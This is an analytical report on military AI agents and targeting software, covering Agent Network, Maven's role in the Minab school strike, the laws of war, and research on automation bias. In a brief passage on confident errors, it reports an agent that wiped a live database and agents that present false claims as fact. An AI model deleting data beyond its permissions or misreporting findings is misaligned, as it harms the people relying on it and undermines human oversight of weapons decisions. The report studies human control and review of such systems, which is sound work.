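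One agent sends the target and the wanted effect to the recommender, which calculates the options as it would for a human user. Because the battle manager no longer makes this request, they have to check how the agent phrased it. The recommender may rank the options correctly for a request that the battle manager would not have made. For example, if the agent requests effectors that can destroy the launcher, the list will not include the jamming aircraft, although ten minutes of jamming might be enough to let the flights pass.

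Three ranked courses of action appear forty seconds after the alert. The staff no longer compile the options, so they need another way to learn which ones the software left out and why. If the list stated that the agents considered only destruction, the staff would see immediately that the jammer was missing. If the same work would have taken eight minutes by hand, the battle manager has gained more than seven minutes for such checks, unless another alert arrives in that time.

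**The choice.** The battle manager picks the second plan, and a commander approves it. Software can fill in and send the order, which saves more typing. If the battle manager instead dismisses the alert because the vehicle looks like a farm truck, the agents may raise it again a minute later when the drone gets a better view. The repeat alert is useful if the new image shows a missile, but a nuisance if it shows hay, so the staff have to decide how long a rejection lasts and which new evidence cancels it.

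The software logs the data, queries, options and decision, so nobody has to write them down from memory. Someone still has to read the log, and it has to include vehicles that the agents dismissed, or the staff can't investigate a missed launcher. Logs are harder to keep complete when units lose their connection. In a 2026 request to companies, listed on HigherGov, the Army asked how an agent platform would update audit logs, models and policies when disconnected users return to the network. Until it reconnects, a unit at the front might be using an outdated goal and threshold.

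The Army wants similar controls for its cyber-defence agents. According to DefenseScoop, administrators must be able to adjust and audit confidence thresholds, halt pending actions within seconds and undo the agents' commands. A firewall block can be undone this way, unlike a rocket strike. Kinney would accept supervision for some tasks but would always keep a person in the loop for irreversible ones such as firing weapons.

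### Can a language model handle the problem?

Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that agents can receive tasks too complex for the language models inside them. He based his argument on the time hierarchy theorem, a computer science result that programs can solve more problems when they have more computing time. For an input of size *n*, for example, a program can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps that no program can solve in *n*² steps. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* applies Sikka's argument to Agent Network.

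A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can perform only a limited number of operations for each one. If a task needs more operations than all the tokens allow, the model can't compute the answer and may produce something that only looks right. A model that replies straight away with ten target numbers can't compare the trillions of ways to assign ten effectors to 20 targets.

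But an agent can call an exact solver or Maven's existing recommender instead of doing the calculation in its own language model. A model can also perform more operations by writing out many more tokens of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The theorem doesn't establish which military tasks are too hard. A staff officer working by hand can't compare trillions of plans either.

In practice, the limit has also moved quickly. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In 2023, the models completed about half of the tasks that take a human expert four minutes. By August 2026, they completed about half of those that take more than 16 hours.

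Sikka's call for care is more persuasive for the step before the calculation, where the language model can still misread an order when turning it into numbers for the solver. The staff can at least have the agent show those numbers before the solver runs and have an officer confirm the few that would change the ranking.

### Confident errors

Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company and edits a publication on agents, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent wiped a live database. In his view, the danger is a confident agent with no restraints, no log and no person responsible for the decision.

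Restraints would prevent the database accident, since an agent that only scans doesn't need permission to delete anything, but they wouldn't stop an agent from presenting a false statement to a commander as fact. Lumbra's tracing should help with claims such as "this vehicle is a launcher", because an analyst can open the image. It is less useful for claims such as "there are no protected sites within 500 metres". The only evidence for that is an empty search result, which would look the same if the agent had searched the wrong coordinates, so the analyst would have to check the search itself.

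Good performance on hard tasks also doesn't reliably predict performance on easy ones. Nichols points out that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He recommends qualifying agents on the specific tasks they will perform, much as the military certifies people, and having human commanders own the risk. His experience comes from running dozens of agents in his basement as a hobby, mostly to find underpriced computer hardware, where a mistake loses him money but doesn't endanger lives.

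Such a qualification needs many trials. An agent that succeeds only 61 percent of the time would pass six tests in a row about one time in 20. The results may also become outdated quickly, since Hegseth wants companies' newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. A new model may change an agent's behavior even if its instructions stay the same. Staff could rerun the old tests automatically, but they would also have to look for mistakes that the previous model never made.

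### Too many agents to govern

An intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many defence offices were starting to deploy agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The official said that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

In March 2026 Google released a tool on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, that lets staff create their own agents. Within five weeks they had made more than 100,000, according to an unnamed Pentagon source cited in Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. Reviewing each agent for one hour would have required 500 people working full time for those five weeks. Reviewers would also have to check how the agents interact. If 50 agents in a headquarters can all exchange data, that means checking 1,225 pairs.

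Some agents need less attention than others, though. The 100,000 agents do jobs such as analysing images and drafting reports, and many were probably experiments that their creators soon abandoned. An agent that drafts travel requests needs only basic security checks, which would leave more time to check those that handle targets. A shared network should also help, because 20 units using one well-tested launcher agent are easier to oversee than 20 units that have each built their own. However, a fault in the shared agent would affect all 20 units at once.

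Sorting agents by risk works only if officials know where each agent's output goes. Suppose someone builds an agent to summarise patrol reports for a weekly briefing, and a colleague later connects it to the pipeline that looks for launchers. The agent is now part of targeting, but the register still lists it as a low-risk writing tool. Officials would need to review an agent whenever someone connects it to a new user or system, and software could detect those connections more reliably than a yearly form.

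### Results since June

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any test or fielding results for Agent Network. Wheatley's November article confirms Lumbra's role but does not give the number of users or an error rate. It is unclear whether the three commands use the agents in daily operations or have only seen demonstrations.

The closest published result comes from Thunderforge, a separate programme that provides planning agents to the Pacific and European commands. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a defence research organisation found that planning teams with the agents completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with equal or better quality. The *Media Monitor* piece is a summary of a Breaking Defense item that also promotes an e-book by the AI company Scale AI. A 100-minute task would take 64 minutes if the time fell by 36 percent, or about 74 if the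 rate of work rose by 36 percent. Either saving would be useful, but the task would still take far longer than seconds. Planning teams still have to read, discuss and agree on what the agents produce.

Other agents and apps came out of the war with Iran. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts built prototypes beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. If Agent Network's developers also work beside its users, the users could tell them which alerts were useless. The developers would still need someone to search for launchers independently to learn which ones the agents missed.

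## The Minab school strike and the compression of human review

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the school was among the sites Maven recommended. US intelligence records still listed the building as part of a military base, although a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade.

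Because the Pentagon has not published the inquiry, much of the public account comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations.

### How many people died

Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Its researchers identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees to link siblings and parents. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The two counts may rely on some of the same lists, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156.

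Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 as the total, but KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report from March, gives 168 as the number of children and adds 14 teachers, which would make the total 182.

### The building changed but the record did not

The school building once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall between the school and the base to 2013 to 2016. The school was still less than 100 yards from the base. According to the legal analysis site Just Security, the school grounds also lost their watchtowers in those years and gained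 three entrances for the public, blue and pink walls, and painted markings for a sports field. The school had also been on the internet for years.

Some American analysts noticed these changes, but the information never reached the military's main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's September investigation. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

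The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated entry. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, then produced coordinates from it, reportedly without checking it against current images.

### Warnings about old intelligence

The software that Central Command used to develop targets had built-in warnings about old intelligence. Three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

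As described, these warnings were about the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. An old record can still be right, since runways and dry docks rarely move. If most of the Iranian records were out of date, most would have carried a warning, and the warnings would not have helped commanders find the few records with a dangerous mistake. CNN's sources did not say how many targets carried a warning.

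Even so, a quick check of every target would have been feasible. Ten analysts working eight-hour days could check 1,000 sites in just over three days, spending 15 minutes on each. Fifteen minutes is enough to open a recent image and search for the place by name, though not for a full intelligence review. The analysts could also have checked buildings near homes and roads first and runways last.

### What Maven is reported to have done

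Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and that some people at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises these findings. The system also cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

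In March, officials had given a different explanation, telling The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. Sources similarly told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

Both accounts can be true. People failed to correct the record years before the war, and Maven may then have turned it into a recommendation that other people trusted. The March accounts were based on a preliminary investigation and appeared less than two weeks after the strike.

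Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If Maven correctly ranked a site that its data listed as a military base, it did what its designers intended, much as Aegis did aboard the Vincennes. But a well-designed recommender should also show how old its data is. Most of the fault lies with the people who passed over the warnings if these were visible beside Maven's recommendation, but the design contributed if Maven imported the record without the warning, leaving it in another program. The public accounts don't show which happened.

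Anthropic's language model Claude was also part of Maven during the war. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

CNN's and Bloomberg's sources describe almost opposite mistakes. Commanders who bypassed a warning trusted the software too little, or at least found the warning inconvenient. Staff who accepted Maven's list because Maven had produced it showed automation bias. Training people to be more sceptical of software would help prevent the second mistake but could make the first more likely, unless the training also covers which outputs deserve trust.

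### Who reviewed the target, and for how long

Retired Gen. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. His assessment fits the reports that commanders approved the strikes, but it does not establish what that person looked at. The Pentagon has not said who reviewed the school or how much time they spent on it.

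The first day's pace, about one target every 86 seconds, is a poor guide to review time. Shalev places the school strike in the opening hour of the war, so staff must have chosen the target before the fighting began. They had probably prepared a large stock of targets, since the first day's rate was about three times the campaign average.

The missile launcher would drive away within minutes, but the school would stay where it was, so the planners could have left it off the first day's list until someone had checked it. The time pressure came from the number of targets that commanders wanted ready for the start of the war. CSIS puts the scale of that first day at ten times what was possible before Maven, without explaining how it calculated the earlier figure. If software makes it possible to list 1,000 targets instead of 100, people have ten times as many records to check, and producing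 the list faster does not speed up those checks.

Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm, who might have done this checking, did not assess the school before the strike. It linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. Hiring more specialists would address a shortage, but if planners no longer had to consult them, hiring more would change little until the Pentagon also required consultation again.

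The faulty record survived for about a decade, including years before Maven could rank targets and effectors, so slow manual work had not protected the school either. Cutting list preparation from hours to minutes removed some of the last chances for a person to open the file and notice something odd, but nobody can say how often people caught such errors under the older method.

### The wrong target and the right weapon

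The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the nearby base. According to EconoTimes, the mission said two cruise missiles hit the school. The missiles apparently hit the place the planners had chosen, so nothing suggests that weapon-to-target matching failed.

In the assignment formula, the error was in the value of the target, Vⱼ, and the probability of success, pᵢⱼ, may have been quite accurate. The record listed a positive military value for a building that should not have been in the table. In the Air Force trial, when software proposed an infrared weapon under cloud, the target was valid but the probability was wrong. That kind of error usually wastes a missile. When the target itself is wrong, a better match makes the result worse, because a more accurate weapon is more likely to destroy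 the school.

The mission's second case may have more to do with the choice of weapon. The mission found that missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area in Lamerd on the same day, killing 22 civilians. If the planners were aiming at something nearby, a munition with a smaller danger area might have spared those people. Central Command denies responsibility for that strike, and the mission's finding doesn't show how the weapon was chosen.

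The difference matters for deciding which of the manual checks would have saved the school.

| Check | Would it have caught the error? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the record with a recent satellite image | Very likely, since the wall, entrances and sports field were visible | Officers reportedly did not do this |
| Search public maps and websites | Very likely, since the school had been online for years | Unknown |
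| Verify records that carried a warning | Probably | Commanders bypassed the warnings |
| Ask civilian-harm specialists | Probably | They did not assess the school |
| Consult the no-strike list | Only if someone had added the school | Unknown |
| Ask a second officer who sees the same record | Probably not | Unknown |
| Check range, flight time and munition | No | The missiles hit the intended building |

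The useful checks all use information from outside the target record. An estimate of civilian harm could have missed the school for the same reason as the second officer. Planners usually look for civilians around a military target, and the record listed this building as part of the target.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. Any of the first four checks seems feasible for a fixed building that the military had kept on file for years.

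### The unpublished inquiry

The military normally studies the results of a strike in three stages. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two within a week, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all relevant images and other intelligence. By early July, nobody had ordered that review. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

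One source said that Pentagon leaders were in "damage control". In 2025 a similar review had contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official instead said that an independent investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, had replaced the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. A source said that both could have gone ahead.

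The general's report reached Central Command in April. The same official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Meanwhile, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved in the strike. This restriction could have been harmful, because commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If one record in 1,000 had the same fault as the school's, the 12,000 targets that followed the first day would have included about 12 more such sites.

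The government has said little publicly. Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and later promised to accept the investigation's result, according to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. In May, Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, conceded only that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

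The UN mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly before the strike. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it. According to Shalev, the mission had written to Washington three times without getting a reply.

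Members of Congress have also repeatedly asked for the inquiry. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow requested its status and a release date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

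### Using AI to verify the records

In July, about two dozen senators asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent another such strike. Some targeting experts hope more AI will help. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, software could automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon has since announced an agentic AI initiative that The Decoder considers a step in this direction.

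For the Minab school, such a comparison would have been simple, because the record listed a military building and public sources showed a school. Software could repeat the comparison for every record every night, long before anyone drew up a target list for the first day of a war.

The staff would still have to sort through false alarms. Suppose a database holds 10,000 targets and 20 of them are civilian sites. A program that flags 18 of those, along with 3 percent of the correct records, would produce about 317 alerts. At ten minutes each, analysts could check them all in about 53 hours of work. This is far less than checking 10,000 records by hand, and a mismatch with a public map is a more specific reason to look than the age of a file. But two civilian sites would remain on the list without an alert, and staff might trust those records more because the software had not flagged them.

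The comparison also has to use separate sources. A language model that reads only the Defense Intelligence Agency's entry will repeat the agency's mistake, however capable it is. Public maps have their own faults, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should prompt an analyst to check the images, not automatically remove the target.

None of this would have helped in February if commanders had bypassed the new alert as they did the old ones. The software could instead hold back any target with an unresolved mismatch until a named officer records which image they looked at and when it was taken. A commander in a hurry could still override the hold, but only one building at a time.

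## What the person who approves must check, and can check

The laws of war already required someone to make the checks that would have saved the Minab school. Those laws also cover the choice of weapon, so software that ranks effectors affects a legal decision.

### The law of precautions

The central text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but customary law imposes similar duties on states whether or not they have joined the treaty. In its online casebook, the International Committee of the Red Cross matches the article to seven customary rules.

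| Duty | What the approver needs to see | When staff can prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is military | A recent image and sources separate from the target record | Days ahead for a building, minutes ahead for a vehicle |
| Choose means that avoid or limit civilian harm | More than one usable effector, with an estimate of harm for each | Once staff know which effectors are free |
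| Hold back if the civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain | The estimate of harm and the reason the target matters | Partly ahead, then again with current information |
| Where there is a choice of targets, pick the one least dangerous to civilians | Other targets that offer a similar gain | While planning |
| Cancel if the attack turns out to be unlawful | News that arrives after approval, and a way to stop | Until it is too late to stop the weapon |

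Planners must do everything feasible to verify a target. Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a Patriot crew with seconds to decide has to do less than a staff with weeks. The treaty's wording is slightly different for fighting at sea or in the air, where it requires "all reasonable" precautions. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, says that attacks from the air on targets on land still fall under the feasibility standard. That standard therefore covers most of the strikes Maven helps to plan.

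The duty to choose the less harmful weapon requires the officer to compare the options. In the launcher example, suppose the launcher is beside a farmhouse and will be exposed for another 14 minutes. The rockets would arrive in three minutes and endanger four people in the house. A small bomb from the fighters would arrive in nine minutes, endanger one person and be just as likely to destroy the launcher. Both would arrive in time, so the law favours the bomb unless there is a good reason against it, such as air defences on the fighters' route. A recommender that ranks by speed would put the rockets first, and an officer who sees only that option can't compare it with the bomb.

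### Can software carry out the legal analysis?

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* states that people must decide whether the attacks they plan, order or carry out are lawful, and that software may inform that decision but not replace it. The ICRC uses the phrase "a human rubber stamp" for someone who attacks solely because of a program's output.

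The ICRC does not oppose such tools. It notes that some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. It adds that software could search public sources for signs of civilians, recognise protective emblems such as the red cross, and help planners choose a less harmful weapon. It also warns that training data can quickly go out of date once a war begins, and that when programs are linked in a chain, an error in one can spread to the others. It wants states to conduct legal reviews of decision software that affects how forces use weapons, as they do for weapons.

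Human Rights Watch's more pessimistic *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision support can degrade the judgment needed to comply with the law, and that the standard of civilian protection may gradually fall as states come to accept probabilities in place of legal assessment.

Some military lawyers take nearly the opposite view, arguing that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. Their argument is most persuasive for verification. Whether a building has a sports field painted outside it is a question of fact, and a program can check 10,000 buildings without the fatigue that affects a human analyst.

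The argument is weaker for proportionality, the comparison of expected civilian harm with expected military gain. The two have no common unit, so a program could compare them only if someone had set an exchange rate, much as staff set a penalty for using a scarce effector. The right rate would depend on circumstances that change during a battle. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces attempts to put numbers on such choices to the Vietnam War, and argues that over-reliance on models could displace the judgment that proportionality needs and make civilian harm seem normal.

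Software influences this judgment even when a person makes it. According to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, these systems shape what decision-makers can anticipate, compare and justify beforehand. If a program estimates deaths from the blast but not from the loss of power at a nearby hospital, the officer may weigh the military gain against an estimate of deaths that is far too low.

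Better tools may also make the law more demanding in practice. A staff that needed 15 minutes to compare each target with public maps could sometimes argue that the check wasn't feasible. That argument is much harder to make if software can check every record overnight.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

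The 2023 version of the directive doesn't require a human operator in the loop. It lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and it exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from that senior review. Yet a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had corrected the same misunderstanding about the previous version.

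The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it seems not to cover a recommender that only displays a list. This is less clear if the same program also sends the approved order to a launcher, because the two together might count as a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets an operator has selected. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agents that propose courses of action belong.

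This matters because some of the directive's rules would help an approver. They require displays that trained operators can easily understand and data sources that relevant staff can examine and audit. A designer who had to follow them would find it hard to justify leaving out the age of a target record.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a pipeline that fires unless someone stops it, but not Agent Network as the Pentagon describes it, because a commander still has to approve each attack. The definition would also exclude software whose user approves every attack with almost no review.

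The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not govern the agents that the Army wants for cyber attacks. The law of precautions still applies to cyber operations that amount to attacks.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum keeps commanders accountable and requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct what they do. It doesn't specify whether the update should cover recommenders.

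The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, giving AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents.

Congress may go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register of failures and near misses. The register would be especially useful because a near miss shows that a check worked. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and gives more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two thirds.

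The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, contrasts the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and notes that the same body of law underlies both. These phrases don't specify how many seconds an officer should spend on a target.

### What fits into 45 seconds

Adm. Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. If it does, the human decision becomes the slowest step, and commanders will be tempted to shorten it too.

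At 80 targets an hour, one of the rates reported for Maven, an officer has 45 seconds for each. A short but serious review might consist of the following steps, with invented times:

- compare the target with a recent image: 20 seconds
- check the date and source of the record: 10 seconds
- read the estimate of civilian harm: 15 seconds
- compare two effectors: 20 seconds
- decide: 10 seconds

That adds up to 75 seconds per target, or 48 targets an hour. To reach 80, the officer has to save 30 seconds on each target, and could do so by skipping the checks of the image and the date, which were the ones most likely to have saved the school.

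The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision, which is slightly too little for this review. If two people check every target separately, each has only 36 seconds.

An officer can spend more time on the hard targets. If 72 of the 80 targets are easy and take 20 seconds each, the other eight can have four and a half minutes each. Sorting targets this way is probably the best use of a fixed hour, but it depends on recognising the hard ones. The outdated record listed the school as a building on a naval base, so it might well have looked like an easy target.

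The number of options causes a similar problem. Some tools in the Air Force trials produced about 300 solutions per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer with five minutes can read only the first 30, and would not see the weapon that would spare the farmhouse if the tool ranked it 40th.

This is easier to fix than the shortage of time for each target. Many of the 300 options are probably variations on a few effectors. If the software grouped them under 12 headings, the officer could read the best option under each in two minutes. The software could also always show the option with the lowest estimated civilian harm beside the one with the highest score. This would add ten seconds and give the officer the comparison that the law requires.

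### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz had earlier overseen Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon.

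People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

A short course, such as an eight-hour introduction to Maven, could therefore bring a soldier who mildly distrusts the software to the level of knowledge at which people accept too much. But the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it can't show that a course would have this effect. Its participants were also not responsible for a real strike.

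In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it noticed 97 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

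When agents scan for launchers, the main danger is that the officer will miss one the agents didn't flag. With a recommended target like the school, the danger is that the officer will follow bad advice, and a button for rejecting proposals helps only with this second danger.

Errors also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. At these rates, a person checking 1,000 recommendations would miss 16 mistakes if the software was wrong 10 percent of the time, and three if it was wrong 1 percent of the time. Better software would still be safer overall, even though the person checking it would miss a larger share of its mistakes.

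None of the subjects in these experiments was an officer approving an attack. Officers are better trained and have more at stake, but they are also more tired and under more pressure, and the ICRC notes in its submission that automation bias is especially strong under stress. In 2025 the Air Force measured how its battle managers worked with software. Results on how often they caught a bad recommendation would be more useful than any of these experiments.

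### Remedies and their cost in time

Supervisors can insert known errors among the recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough.

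Planting errors in 2 percent of 80 cases an hour would take about 72 seconds of the reviewer's time each hour. Supervisors would need about 31 hours of reviewing to collect 50 results, and even then a measured catch rate of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Exercises are the safer place to start, because in a real operation a planted false target that gets past the reviewer must never reach a weapon.

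*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss what an aid failed to flag and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not reduce the misses. A second reviewer therefore needs different sources, as with Fire Weaver, and should not see the first reviewer's answer. The second check roughly doubles the work, so a busy cell might reserve it for buildings near homes.

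The officer must check the age of the data. A date is easy to display and takes a second or two to read, but commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, so displaying the date is not enough. The warning would probably work better if it appeared only where age matters, for example on city buildings but not on runways.

**Recorded reasons.** *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), also by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found fewer such errors among people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Writing a reason makes an officer accountable in a similar way, though the study did not test written reasons. If writing one adds 15 seconds to a 45-second review, the rate falls from 80 targets an hour to 60. Officers may also start pasting in the same sentence, which would be harder if they were asked what the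 newest image shows.

Software can ask for the officer's own judgment before showing its recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people stop and think, using an AI that gave advice about food. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than adding explanations did, but people liked them least. An armed force that chooses software by its users' preferences may therefore reject the safer design.

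A slow mode need not apply to every target. If one target in ten gets five minutes and the rest get 45 seconds each, the average is about 70 seconds, which allows about 51 targets an hour. Crews facing incoming missiles would need an exemption.

Most of these remedies don't require new law. The Cove offers five draft procedures that a single unit could adapt. But a unit can't set its own pace if headquarters demands 80 targets an hour, so the commander who sets the quota also decides how much checking is possible.

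### People also make mistakes without software

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he got wrong in August 2009, while leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan. The platoon was 20 hours into a firefight, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

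No software misled him. Every source agreed, but they may have been evidence of different things. The intercepts suggested that the enemy was near, and two teams saw movement, but neither showed who was moving. Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer intentions from context. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. But an airliner can still be present when the radar picture is uncluttered, as the shooting down of Iran Air 655 showed.

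Cases like his show that unaided human judgment isn't a safe standard. They don't show that software with a hurried approver is better, because that depends on the mistakes the two make together. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, five of them wrong, and a reviewer catches three of the five but also rejects four of the 95 good ones. The review raises the total number of mistakes from five to six, but it cuts wrong attacks from five to two, and the staff can often reconsider the four good targets later. If the wrong targets are schools, most people would accept that trade. If the targets are incoming missiles, the four wrong rejections could lead to more deaths than the review prevents.

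The objection also supports a use of software that gets less attention than ranking. An officer could choose the target and effector first, and the program could then look for reasons the choice might be wrong, such as a newer image, a civilian place name on the map at the target, cloud that could interfere with an infrared weapon, or friendly troops at a reported enemy position. The officer would still have to resist dismissing the warning, but would not start from the program's answer.
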